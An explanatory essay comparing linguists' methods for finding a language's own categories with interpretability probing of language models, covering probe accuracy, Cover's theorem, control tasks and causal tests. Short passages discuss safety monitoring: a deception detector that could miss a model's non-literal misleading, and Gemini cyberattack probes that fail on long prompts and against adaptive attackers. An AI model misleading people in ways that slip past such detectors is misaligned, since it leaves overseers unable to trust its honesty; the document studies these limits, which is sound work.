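# Eliciting a Model's Own Conceptual Categories Without Imposing Human Ones

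## What does it mean to impose categories on a language or a model?

Eliciting a model's own categories means finding out how a language model groups its inputs, without assuming that it groups them as people do. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict what comes next in text by training on very large amounts of it; chatbots run on such models. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside these networks, often begin with a *researcher-supplied label*, a category they chose before looking at the model, such as "truth" or "sentiment". A *model-native category* is harder to find. It is a group of inputs that the model itself treats alike in its processing or behaviour, whether or not people have a word for it. Linguists who describe little-known languages have methods for a similar problem, which they have faced for more than a century. Few studies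 apply those methods to models by name, so most of the parallels are analogies, some closer than others.

### Putting things in and on

In English, a cassette goes *in* its case and an apple goes *in* a bowl, while a ring goes *on* a finger and a cup goes *on* a table. *In* marks containment, whether the fit is tight or loose. Korean verbs divide the same scenes differently. Choi and Bowerman (1991), in *Learning to express motion events in English and Korean*, found that the verb *kkita* covers actions that fit two things tightly together, whether one ends up inside the other or on its surface. Many other verbs cover looser placements. The examples below come from that paper and from Choi, McDonough and colleagues (1999), *Early Sensitivity to Language-Specific Spatial Categories in English and Korean*.

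| Action | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| cassette into its case | in | *kkita* |
| apple into a bowl | in | *nehta* |
| ring onto a finger | on | *kkita* |
| loose ring onto a pole | on | *nehta* |
| one Lego piece onto another | on | *kkita* |
| cup onto a table | on | *nohta* |
| magnet onto a refrigerator | on | *pwuthita* |
| hat onto a head | on | *ssuta* |

Choi and colleagues point out that Korean has no word equivalent to the English *in*. A speaker can add a noun for "interior" to make containment explicit, but this is optional and a little unusual.

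Suppose a linguist who knows none of this asks a bilingual speaker to translate a list of English phrases. For "put in", the speaker pictures an apple and a bowl and offers *nehta*. For "put on", the speaker pictures a cup and a table and offers *nohta*. The linguist now has an entry for each phrase and the two languages seem to match, but *kkita* has not come up. If the speaker had pictured a cassette, the linguist would have recorded *kkita* as the word for "put in", and if the speaker had pictured a ring, as the word for "put on". The linguist could not tell from the list alone that both answers reflected a single category. In *A Guide to Stimulus-Based Elicitation for Semantic Categories*, Majid warns generally against inferring that two expressions mean the same thing because they can translate each other.

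Some evidence for the Korean category does not depend on translation. Choi and colleagues showed pairs of filmed scenes to children between 18 and 23 months old, 20 of them learning English and 10 learning Korean, and played sentences with and without the word *in* or *kkita*. When they heard the word, the English learners looked toward containment and the Korean learners toward tight fit. The Korean group was small, but the finding agrees with an earlier production study, described in the same paper, in which children aged two to three and a half told an experimenter what to do with rings, poles, Lego and doll's clothes. Even the youngest sorted the actions more like adult speakers of their own language than like children their age learning another language.

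Researchers still disagree about exactly what *kkita* means. In *Korean putting verbs do not categorize space contrastively*, Kawachi (2007) rejects the "tight fit" gloss and argues that the verb describes sliding one object along the inner or outer sides of another so that the two rub. The argument is partly grammatical. In compound verbs, *kkita* fills the slot for the manner or cause of a movement, while *nehta* fills the slot for its path. Chang, Choi and Ko raise a different doubt. They asked Korean-speaking adults and children aged three to six to describe scenes that varied both the objects and the visible signs of fit. Both groups relied on what they knew about the pair of objects, such as that rings tend to fit tightly on fingers, and this reliance grew with age.

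In semantics, the *extension* of a word is the set of things it applies to, and its *intension* is the abstract meaning that determines what belongs in that set. A linguist can collect parts of an extension fairly directly, by showing people things and noting which word they use, but has to infer the intension, and more than one may fit the examples. "Tight fit" and "slides with friction" both cover the cassette, the ring and the Lego. But a peg that drops loosely into a hole and then swells until it sticks would match only "tight fit", because nothing rubbed on the way in.

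### Describing a language by its own categories

The demand that linguists describe each language by its own categories goes back above all to the anthropologist Franz Boas. The preface to his *Handbook of American Indian Languages* (1911) describes something close to the translation-list problem across a whole institution. For about twenty years, the Bureau of American Ethnology had collected material by having people fill in printed schedules. This produced many vocabularies but left the essential features of how the languages built their words unknown. Grammars were no better, because their writers kept fitting American languages into a European form. Boas wanted the *Handbook*'s choice of categories to "depend entirely on the inner form of each language" (Boas's introduction, quoted in *Comparative concepts and descriptive categories in crosslinguistic studies*, Haspelmath, 2010). American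 fieldworkers today are still wary of assimilating one language to another, according to *The monolingual approach in American linguistic fieldwork* (Thomas, 2020).

Boas gave an example from Pawnee, which has a very weak *r* made with the tongue hardly leaving the palate. Europeans heard this consonant sometimes as *l* and sometimes as *r*, *n* or *d*, and some observers concluded that speakers of "primitive" languages pronounced their words carelessly. Boas answered that the sound varied no more than an English *r* does from word to word, and that the listeners were sorting it into the consonants they already knew. One could often guess a recorder's nationality from the transcription. Likewise, people on the North Pacific coast, whose languages have several *l*-like sounds where English has one, heard the English word *close* differently at different times.

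Linguists later separated the two kinds of description that this example mixes. Phonetics describes speech sounds as physical events, while phonemics describes which differences in sound can change one word into another in a given language. The encyclopedia article *Emic and etic* gives the example of the *r* in *great*, which sounds quite different when a Scot and a Londoner say the same word. In the 1950s the linguist Kenneth Pike wanted to extend the distinction to all human behaviour, so he dropped the "phon-" to get *etic* and *emic*. An *emic category* is a distinction that matters within the system being described, while an etic description uses distinctions that an observer brings from outside. Pike thought both were useful, and fieldworkers build *etic grids*, arrays of finely varied stimuli, to plot a language's own groupings on them.

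Haspelmath makes a related distinction about grammar. Well into the nineteenth century, grammarians commonly used the six cases of Latin to describe languages without case endings. For English this yields a nominative *John*, an accusative *John*, a dative *to John*, an ablative *from John*, and so on. Haspelmath concedes that such descriptions worked, since readers could use them to tell acceptable expressions from unacceptable ones. But they misrepresented the language's structure. The nominative and accusative of the noun *John* are the same form, given two names because Latin distinguishes the two cases.

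Haspelmath's remedy is to separate two kinds of category. *Descriptive categories* belong to one language, and linguists must define them separately for each one. *Comparative concepts* are tools that linguists make for comparing languages. They are not needed by speakers and cannot be right or wrong, only more or less useful. For example, a comparative "dative" might be defined as any word marker whose functions include marking the recipient with verbs like *give* or *sell*, provided the language marks the thing given differently. The Russian Dative and the Finnish Allative both fit this definition. The Dative-Accusative of Nivkh, a language of the Russian Far East, does not, despite its name, because it marks a person whom someone causes to act and never the recipient of a gift. A match means only that the categories share what the definition specifies, and the Russian Dative has many other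 properties that the definition does not cover.

Many linguists disagree. Those in the generative tradition usually assume that languages draw their categories from a common stock, which may be innate. If they are right, a category carried over from Latin or English may not be foreign. Haspelmath replies that the tests for a category differ from language to language, so linguists pick the tests that give the result they favour. For example, whether the Thai word *dii* is a verb or an adjective depends on whose criteria one adopts. Haspelmath grants that languages have some things in common, and that nouns and verbs, for instance, look much alike across languages. But his argument means that anyone who carries a category from one language to another has to justify doing so.

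### Looking for categories inside a model

A language model splits its input into short pieces, often words or parts of words, and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It then processes the lists in a series of stages called *layers*. Each layer computes a new list for every piece, using that piece's previous list and the lists for other pieces. An *activation* is the list that one layer computes for one piece. In a large model, an activation has thousands of entries, and nobody assigns them meanings in advance.

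Researchers can study such a system from outside or from inside. In a behavioural test, they vary the input and compare the outputs, much as a fieldworker might show someone a ring and a finger and write down the verb. The most common way to look inside is a *probe*, a small classifier that learns to predict a label from activations. To train a probe for the label "person", the researcher collects sentences, marks which words refer to people, runs the sentences through the model and saves the activations at one layer. A simple probe then learns a weight for each entry of the activation *h*. It multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the results and a constant, *w·h + b*, and converts the total into a probability that the word refers to a person. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on sentences it was not trained on.

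The weights *w* also define a direction in the space of possible activations. In one sense of the word, a *feature* is such a direction, a single neuron or some other component of activations that a researcher proposes as a unit of the model's representation. The proposal can be wrong, because a direction can help predict a label even if the model doesn't use it.

The probing experiment tests only whether the model encodes "person", so the researcher can't learn from the score whether the model uses some other category instead. A model might group people with companies, gods and talking animals, as things that can want something. If the researcher's sentences contrast people with tables and rocks, a probe for "person" may still do very well, because both categories cover the same things in those sentences. The probe's errors could reveal the difference if the test sentences included a few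 companies and the researcher read through the errors. Otherwise the researcher will report that the model encodes "person".

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make a similar complaint about their own field in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that researchers who have searched models for human linguistic structure, truth and safety are biased towards finding what they would like to find. The best-known example is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI reported in 2017, a single unit whose activation tracked reasonably well whether a sentence was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write *sentiment* with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has yet worked out. Some typologists follow a similar convention, writing "the Russian Dative" with a capital letter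 for the category of one language and "dative" in lower case for the comparative concept. Both conventions help readers avoid equating the two categories too quickly, but researchers still have to find out where they differ.

Hewitt and colleagues assume, rather than show, that people and machines have different concepts. They discuss the opposite view, that models will come to share human concepts as they grow, which is roughly the counterpart of the idea that all languages share a universal stock of categories. They object that models still react to changes of input that mean nothing to a person, and that systems better than people at some task are likely to move further from human concepts. Both objections seem reasonable, but they give little indication of how far any particular category has drifted in any particular model, and some would question whether there is a fact of the matter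 about which categories a model has.

### Three different mistakes

"Imposing categories" covers three mistakes, which different evidence exposes. One is to force a foreign category onto the system, as grammarians did when they applied Latin cases to English nouns. The test is whether the distinction affects how the system works. For example, we can check whether calling *John* accusative explains anything about English, or whether the direction that a probe found affects the model's processing. But an unfamiliar arrangement doesn't by itself prove that a category was forced. Majid reports John Lucy's charge that words for colour or space may form a set only "because the analyst so groups them", but also describes evidence against it from Arrernte, an Australian language. Arrernte colour words are not a separate grammatical class and belong to a larger group of words for the surfaces of things.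 Yet when speakers gave the first word that came to mind, they overwhelmingly responded to colour words with other colour words. This gives an outsider some support for treating colour as a category in Arrernte.

Missing a native category is harder to notice because it produces no odd result. The linguist with the translation list has two good answers and no reason to suspect that *kkita* exists. Better translations of "put in" would not help much, and neither would a more accurate probe for "person". Choosing scenes or inputs without those labels in mind might help.

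The remaining mistake is to find a native category but draw its boundary in the wrong place. If Kawachi is right, *kkita* expresses a Korean category whose clear cases everybody lists correctly, but "tight fit" misdescribes its boundary. The sentiment neuron may be another example. Clear cases cannot expose this mistake because they fit every rival description, so the investigator needs borderline cases that fit one description but not another. The mistakes can also occur together. A linguist who files *kkita* under both "put in" and "put on" imposes containment on the verb and misses the category it expresses.

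Safety researchers use labels like "deception" to build detectors and to judge whether a model is being honest. If a model groups some ways of misleading people together with tact or storytelling, a detector trained on examples of plain lying may miss them, and its operators would take the low reading as evidence that the model is honest.

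## Why can an accurate probe miss the model's own categories?

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with how the model groups its inputs, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model than it may seem.

### How a probe learns its label

Most probes are logistic regressions. Given an activation *h*, the probe computes a probability:

*p = σ(w·h + b)*, where *σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))*

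The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, and a total of 2 becomes about 0.88. Training means finding weights *w* and a constant *b* that bring these probabilities close to the labels. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind did this for probes that catch requests for help with cyberattacks. In outline:

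1. Label each prompt 1 if it seeks help with an attack and 0 otherwise, and save its activations at a layer somewhere in the middle of the model.
2. Compute *p* for every prompt with the current weights. A prompt has one activation for each piece of text, so the simplest probe averages their totals.
3. Add up the errors. The usual measure, cross-entropy, is −ln *p* for a prompt labelled 1 and −ln(1 − *p*) for a prompt labelled 0. Giving an attack a probability of 0.9 costs 0.11, and giving it 0.1 costs 2.30.
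4. Shift the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total error, then return to step 2. Kramár and colleagues go through the whole training set 1,000 times.
5. Use separate prompts to choose a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm, and others to test it.

The five steps change only *w* and *b*, not the model, and none of them depends on what the model's later layers do with *h*.

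A fieldworker who asks "How do you say *in*?" also chooses the category first. Korean has no equivalent, but a helpful speaker will usually offer a verb, which hides this. Training a probe carries a similar risk, because step 4 produces some set of weights whatever the labels are. A Korean speaker might at least object that the answer depends on what goes into what. With a probe, the closest equivalent is a low score, which *Excess Separability* (2026) points out shows only that a linear probe could not recover the label at that layer. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) similarly criticizes probing for only tracking how predictable predefined categories are, and proposes a variant that forms finer groups from coarse labels.

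### How many labellings a plane can separate

High accuracy on the training examples is also easier to get than it sounds. A linear probe without the constant *b* separates the 1s from the 0s with a plane through the origin, or a line in two dimensions. For four points on a sheet of paper, no two of them in line with the origin, a line through the origin can separate the 1s from the 0s in 8 of the 16 possible labelings.

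The information theorist Thomas Cover studied the general case. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, the count in Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, is:

*C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1) ]*

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the old points stays separable if the new point takes the label of the side it falls on. If a separating plane can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so one old labelling gives two new ones. Forcing a plane through a given point removes one dimension, so this happens for *C(N, d−1)* of the old labellings. Hence *C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1)*, and repeating the step gives the formula.

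If there are no more points than dimensions, a plane can separate every labelling. With exactly 2*d* points it can separate half of them, because the sum then covers the lower half of a symmetrical row of binomial coefficients. When *d* is large, the share falls from nearly all to nearly none within a narrow band around 2*d*. For activations with 4,096 entries, the halfway point is 8,192 examples. (The constant *b* acts as one more dimension and raises this to 8,194.)

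Probe studies often work at about this scale. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for four concepts on several open models, including Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. They used 70% of their examples for training. The last column below applies Cover's formula to their numbers.

| Concept | Labelled examples | Training examples | Random labellings that a plane could separate |
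|---|---|---|---|
| investigation | 8,296 | about 5,800 | practically all |
| democracy | 10,270 | about 7,200 | practically all |
| ambition | 11,854 | about 8,300 | about one in eight |
| envy | 15,350 | about 10,700 | practically none |

If Abdelwahab and colleagues had labelled each "democracy" example by coin toss, a plane would almost certainly still have separated the training set, though training might have taken a long time to find it. But the formula assumes that the points are in *general position*, meaning here that any 4,096 of them are linearly independent. Identical activations break this condition. For instance, before the first layer, two sentences that end in the same full stop have the same final vector, so no probe can tell them apart. The probes Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on those vectors scored close to 50%.

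Cover's result concerns *fitting*, or reproducing the labels of examples the probe has already seen. *Generalisation* is getting the labels of new examples right, and a plane that fits random labels does no better than guessing at that. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some planes that separate the old points put it on one side and some put it on the other. With 8,192 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions, his formula gives a new point about a 98% chance of being ambiguous. Fitting without generalising is also common in practice. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 probes fitted their training examples well, but only 165 generalised. The other 426 failed almost completely on test examples.

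This is why researchers report accuracy on held-out examples. Abdelwahab and colleagues also compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 weights, and it was still accurate. In 80 dimensions, a plane can separate only half of the random labellings of 160 points, so a probe that small cannot fit thousands of examples by luck.

### What a score on new examples leaves open

High accuracy on held-out data shows that a probe hasn't merely fit its training examples, but not that the model groups inputs the way the label does. Suppose a model distinguishes eight kinds of sentence, about dogs, doctors, trees, kettles, rivers, wars, songs and Tuesdays, and the activations for each kind form a tight cluster. With only eight clusters in thousands of dimensions, a plane can normally separate any group of them from the rest. A researcher could label the dogs, kettles, wars and songs 1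 and the rest 0, and the probe would do very well on new sentences, because each would fall in one of the same clusters. Probes would succeed for all 35 ways of splitting the eight kinds into two groups of four. The first probe's accuracy would therefore be good evidence that the model distinguishes dogs from doctors, but no evidence that it has a category of dogs, kettles, wars and songs.

A harder test holds out whole kinds of things instead of single sentences. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) considers all 35 ways of splitting eight experimental conditions into two groups of four. For each split, it measures ordinary held-out accuracy, then trains a classifier on three conditions from each group and tests it on the remaining two, repeating this for all 16 possible combinations. A probe that had found a direction for living things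 should extend from dogs and doctors to trees, whereas learning an arbitrary group such as dogs, kettles and wars would give no reason to add songs.

Even if a probe passed the harder test, we would still be unsure of the category's boundary. The probe for "person", for example, might actually respond to anything that can want something. Truth probes had this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how classifiers that separated true statements from false ones failed to generalize to simple negations. Critics suspected that the classifiers had found something that merely accompanied truth in the training data, which their designers had not meant to measure and which the accuracy scores did not reveal.

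### Memorised words and unneeded tenses

Two older papers shaped how researchers now check probes. Both used networks that are tiny by today's standards.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) worried that a probe might learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to predict each English word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For comparison, they built a *control task* by giving every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. *Dog* might always count as an adverb, for example, and *the* as a plural noun. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

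| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| one hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| one hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with a hidden layer, itself a small neural network, scored only a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, and it also learned nearly all of the nonsense task. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the nonsense task. Hewitt and Liang therefore argue that a probe's accuracy depends on what the probe itself can learn as well as on the model's representations.

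Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy also changes which ELMo layer appears to represent grammatical information better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2%) than on the second (96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which gives the probe a shortcut for guessing their part of speech. A probe on a version of ELMo with untrained context layers reached 96.3%, so accuracy barely distinguished trained context layers from untrained ones.

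*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to this control because real words can change category, as *love* does between noun and verb, while the control task gives each word a single tag. The ideal way to solve the control task is pure memorisation, which makes it an odd stand-in for grammar. This objection seems right, and it limits what selectivity can show. High selectivity means that the probe did not rely only on memorising words, but it does not show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

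In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, since it never varied. They then probed the networks for tense using other sentences. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a similar network trained on mixed tenses. Results for singular and plural nouns were similar.

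Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors with which the networks started. When Ravichander and colleagues used random vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 71%, still above the 50% expected from guessing and still about equal whether or not the property had varied in training. In an artificial version of the experiment, networks compared the first letters of two strings of *a*s and *b*s, and the researchers inserted a *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the task, but smaller networks retained less information about it.

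The linguists' distinction between emic and etic is a useful comparison, though Ravichander and colleagues don't draw it. A recording can show the difference between a Scot's *r* and a Londoner's, but that difference never distinguishes one English word from another. Similarly, activations can preserve a difference between inputs that plays no part in what the network does. Ravichander and colleagues' finding is harder to apply to a modern language model, which is trained to predict text of every kind. Tense is certainly useful for that task, so researchers can't assume a property is unneeded and have to check what the model does with it.

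### How probe studies have changed

Control tasks are still standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability for safety, defines selectivity as Hewitt and Liang did. But recent studies tend to design the control around a specific suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examines states from a model's step-by-step reasoning, some of which help the model reach an answer when transplanted. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe predicting success could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the true labels within each position. The real probes outscored the shuffled-label control by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where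 guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, so they were evidently detecting more than position.

*Excess Separability*, which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, adds another baseline, the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. Other methods need other baselines. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) studies probes that take the difference between the average activations of two groups. These probes have little capacity to memorise, so the paper uses random directions as well as random labels. When researchers search thousands of individual dimensions for the best one, they should expect it to score above 50% by chance. In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) therefore drew random groups of 50 tokens, the pieces into which models split text, and set the threshold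 at the score that only 5% of groups exceeded, which was 0.63 to 0.65 depending on the model. The best dimensions for real concepts averaged 0.85 to 0.88.

A probe can pass a random-label control without revealing a category the network learned. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) fitted classifiers to a network that read numbers in base 8, and tested them on numbers outside its training set. The classifiers scored at chance with random labels but up to 100% with real ones, even on a copy of the network that had never been trained. One of the easy targets was the remainder after division by 8, which is just the last digit in base 8, so the untrained copy only had to pass its input along. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity, a large gap between accuracy on real and random labels, to mean that a representation "genuinely encodes" a property. That may be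 true of the untrained copy too, but it isn't evidence about any category the network learned.

For truth and similar labels, researchers have shifted their emphasis from accuracy to transfer. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* treats performance on unfamiliar kinds of data as more important than performance on familiar ones, because of the trouble with negations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that a truth probe trained on a single task can fail when the layer, instructions or question difficulty changes. It also cites earlier work in which training on more than 40 datasets helped. A probe that still works after such changes is more likely to track something the model itself represents, though it could also have learned separate cues that together cover the training datasets.

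Researchers also compare what a probe reads with what affects the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B as it judged statements under an instruction to answer falsely, and broke them down into 16,384 learned features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features that were on both lists changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number that were only on the probe's list. The gap narrowed to 12% against 9% when they chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. So the features that a probe weights most heavily are a poor guide to what the model uses, though they are not irrelevant. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the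 opposite mismatch in image models that count objects, where parts of the middle layers influenced the answer even though probes could barely read the count from them.

### When the human label is the right one

A probe used for monitoring doesn't need to match the model's own categories. Kramár and colleagues want to know whether a prompt seeks help with a cyberattack, and the people who run the system decide what counts as an attack. If the probe detects such prompts reliably, it doesn't matter whether Gemini groups them together or uses the information the probe relies on.

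Probes also cost very little to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues' best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Errors fell further when Flash classified the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

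Starting from a human label can even be an advantage. The main alternative, a sparse autoencoder, learns a large dictionary of features without labels. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons in which the researchers specified the concepts beforehand, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Across the 113 tasks in one of them, classifiers built on the autoencoder's features did not outperform those built directly on the activations. Peng and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's reconstruction loses some information that a probe on the original activations can still use. They recommend autoencoders instead for finding concepts that the researcher could not have named in advance. This division between the two methods fits the evidence fairly well, and it means that the success of probes as monitors is no reason to use them to discover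 a model's categories.

The two uses are easy to confuse. Abdelwahab and colleagues defend probes as a way to monitor for concepts that people specify while using little compute, and note that an autoencoder's users cannot choose which concepts it will find. But they also describe their probes as showing what a model is "thinking" about. When the "envy" probe gives a score above 0.5, the activation resembles those of texts labelled envious in whatever respects the probe has learned to detect. This may be enough to flag a passage for review. To say that the model has a category of envy, we would also need to know how it treats jealousy, admiration and resentment, and whether its behaviour reflects the same distinctions.

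Even as monitors, probes can fail outside the conditions of their training. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because averaging over a long text obscured a few harmful lines. Using the highest-scoring parts instead helped. The fault was in how the probe combined its scores, so a probe can fail this way even when its label matches one of the model's own categories. The new probe designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

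## How do linguists learn a language without translation?

Some linguists avoid asking "How do you say *in*?" by working entirely in the language they want to describe. They work without an interpreter or a *contact language*, meaning a language such as English or Spanish that they share with the speaker. This *monolingual method* still involves two languages, but, as Thomas explains, the fieldworker rather than the speaker has to connect them. The speaker simply talks, without having to search for a translation, and the fieldworker works out what the words mean. The speaker no longer fits answers to English phrases, though the fieldworker may still do so.

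Kenneth Pike, the linguist who coined *emic* and *etic*, made the method famous by performing it on stage. He trained missionaries to translate the Bible into unwritten languages, often in places where they shared no language with anyone. *On Planning for a Monolingual Demonstration* (Pike, 1996) dates the first performance to 1936, when a student at a training camp in Arkansas asked what would happen if no translation into English was possible. The student spoke Dutch, so Pike started eliciting Dutch words from her. By 1946 he was performing for the Linguistic Society of America, with a language that the organisers did not identify to him.

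### Twenty minutes with a stranger

The University of Michigan filmed one of these sessions in 1977. Pike knew only that the speaker's language was not Mixtec, a Mexican language that Pike spoke and the other man did not. Thomas describes what happened:

1. Pike greeted the speaker in Mixtec. The speaker answered in his own language, and Pike repeated the answer, wrote it on a whiteboard in phonetic symbols and put "Hi" beside it as a guess.
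2. He picked up an object and apparently asked for its name in Mixtec, then repeated and wrote down the reply. After two objects he dropped the Mixtec and just held things up expectantly.
3. He elicited words for colours and numbers, then phrases that combined nouns with adjectives and possessives.
4. He mimed actions, such as "I hit you" and "The stick falls", to get verbs and whole sentences.
5. After 20 minutes he turned to the audience and gave a provisional account, in English, of the language's sounds and sentence structure.
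6. Only then did the speaker switch to English. The two men went through the guessed meanings, and the speaker revealed that the language was Javanese.

By greeting the speaker in Mixtec, Pike could be friendly without offering a language the speaker could switch to. If he had used English, the speaker might have answered in English.

Pike chose his props so that he could change one thing at a time. For example, he brought leaves of different sizes, preferably from the same plant. If the bigger leaf came from another plant, a new word might describe its size or name the plant, and he would not be able to tell which.

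| Comparison | What stays the same | What a change in the answer could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| small leaf, large leaf | the plant | how the language expresses size |
| white flower, red flower | the kind of flower, ideally | the colour word and its place in the phrase |
| one stone, three stones | the kind of object | the number word, and whether nouns have a plural |
| small twig, large branch | the material | whether one noun covers both |

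Linguists then use the first answers to study grammar. According to Language Log's *Language learning in the field*, Pike used a handful of nouns, numbers and colours to explore how the language forms plurals, whether "red flower" is built differently from "the flower is red", and whether an adjective changes its form to match its noun. Mimed actions can help show how a language marks the roles people play in a sentence. In Basque, for instance, a person who falls takes the same case ending as a person who gets hit, while the person who does the hitting takes another. A fieldworker could discover this by miming "I hit you", "You hit me" and "I fall", which put the same person in each role.

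Pike held back the speaker's translation until he had committed to an analysis, so the translation was a real check on it. But he wrote his own English guesses on the board from the first minute, so Thomas argues that the procedure is still a kind of translation. The linguist holds up a rock to get the word for "rock" and expects the language to have one. Thomas suggests letting the speaker choose which objects to talk about, or even which objects go on the table, since this might show how the language classifies natural things.

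### When the speaker doesn't cooperate

Pike described several of his failures, and each exposes an assumption behind the method. In one session he held up a stick, and the speaker replied, "That is something that you kill birds with." Replies like this delayed many of the first words by an hour. Pike had assumed that anyone shown an object would give its ordinary name, but a speaker might just as easily mention its use, material or owner. The length of this reply suggested that it wasn't simply a name. If the speaker had instead used a short word meaning "bird-killer", Pike might have recorded it as the word for "stick". The philosopher W. V. Quine based a famous argument about translation on a similar uncertainty.

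Another time, Pike wanted to compare "You are walking" with "He is walking". Changing only the walker should change only the part of the sentence that refers to the walker. But when he got to the second sentence, the speaker said, "He is a good man, isn't he?" The speaker still chose what to mention, even though Pike had controlled the scene.

The same thing can happen with much more carefully designed materials. For *Enhancing data collection through linguistic competence in a field language*, González Pérez (2024) made 126 videos and pictures to study how speakers of Phola, a language of rural Yunnan in China, talk about size. In one video, a short man fails to reach an object and a taller man succeeds. Two speakers spent their time guessing where the video had been filmed, and said of the reaching only that the man couldn't do it. González Pérez then asked them why, in Phola, which Pike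 could not have done on stage because he did not yet know how to say "why". One of them answered that the man's body was short. On a later viewing, they compared the two men, saying that he was not as tall as the other.

In a third failure, the speaker answered every question but mixed three languages. She returned Pike's greeting in Mandarin, named household things in her home language and named market goods in a trade language. Her first three words made Pike think that pitch distinguished words, but after that he could hear no sign of it. While he was explaining the language's structure to the audience, she told his wife that she had been switching languages. Pike had assumed that one person's answers would all belong to one language. He later recommended telling speakers beforehand to use the language of their own village.

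In Australia, a speaker said nothing for about seven minutes in front of an audience of 1,200. Pike learned afterwards that people in the speaker's community had to establish how a newcomer was related to them before talking, because speaking to the wrong women would count as incest. He had assumed that anyone would answer a stranger's questions. Sometimes Pike completed a session but got the analysis wrong. Language Log quotes someone who watched him work with a speaker of Kinande, a Bantu language, in the mid-1980s. After an hour of very little progress, Pike announced, "I don't think it's Bantu."

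### Waiting, and coloured paper clips

Pike chose every topic himself, but Leonard Bloomfield, a leading American linguist of the early twentieth century, reportedly tried to let the speaker choose. Charles Voegelin, a younger colleague, wrote that Bloomfield would take down a sentence, read it aloud and wait for the speaker to say something else. If he was missing a verb form, he preferred to lead the speaker into using it rather than invent one and ask whether it was correct. Thomas notes that William Samarin, who wrote a field manual in 1967, had heard enough private doubts about this account to want it confirmed.

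Whether or not Bloomfield really worked this way, waiting lets the speaker decide what to say, so a category the linguist never thought of can come up. But waiting is slow, and if a form never appears, the linguist can't tell whether the language lacks it or the speaker had no occasion to use it.

Edward Sapir, a student of Boas, depended on bilingual speakers and struggled when he had none. In 1915 he worked with Ishi, apparently the last speaker of Southern Yana, a language of northern California. Sapir complained that Ishi's English was too crude for this work and that "sista" could mean "sister" or "brother". Nobody could tell from the English word alone whether Ishi had misunderstood *sister* or was using it for a Yana category that covered both.

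Sapir had more success when he stopped relying on English. He arranged paper clips on a table like a family tree, with one colour for males and another for females, and elicited the Yana terms for the relatives they represented. He thought the results had every sign of being correct. The clips replaced English kinship words with two visible properties, position in the family and sex, that Ishi could match to his own terms. They were a small etic grid, limited to the distinctions Sapir had built into it. If a term also depended on which sibling was older, for instance, the clips would not have shown it unless Sapir had added a way to mark age.

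### What speakers tell a learner

The main argument for learning the language is that its distinctions can disappear when linguists work through a contact language. Phola has five basic demonstratives, for things near the speaker, near the listener, uphill, downhill and across. Mandarin has two, *zhè* ("this") and *nà* ("that"). When González Pérez worked through Mandarin, speakers used *zhè* and *nà* inconsistently to translate the five Phola words.

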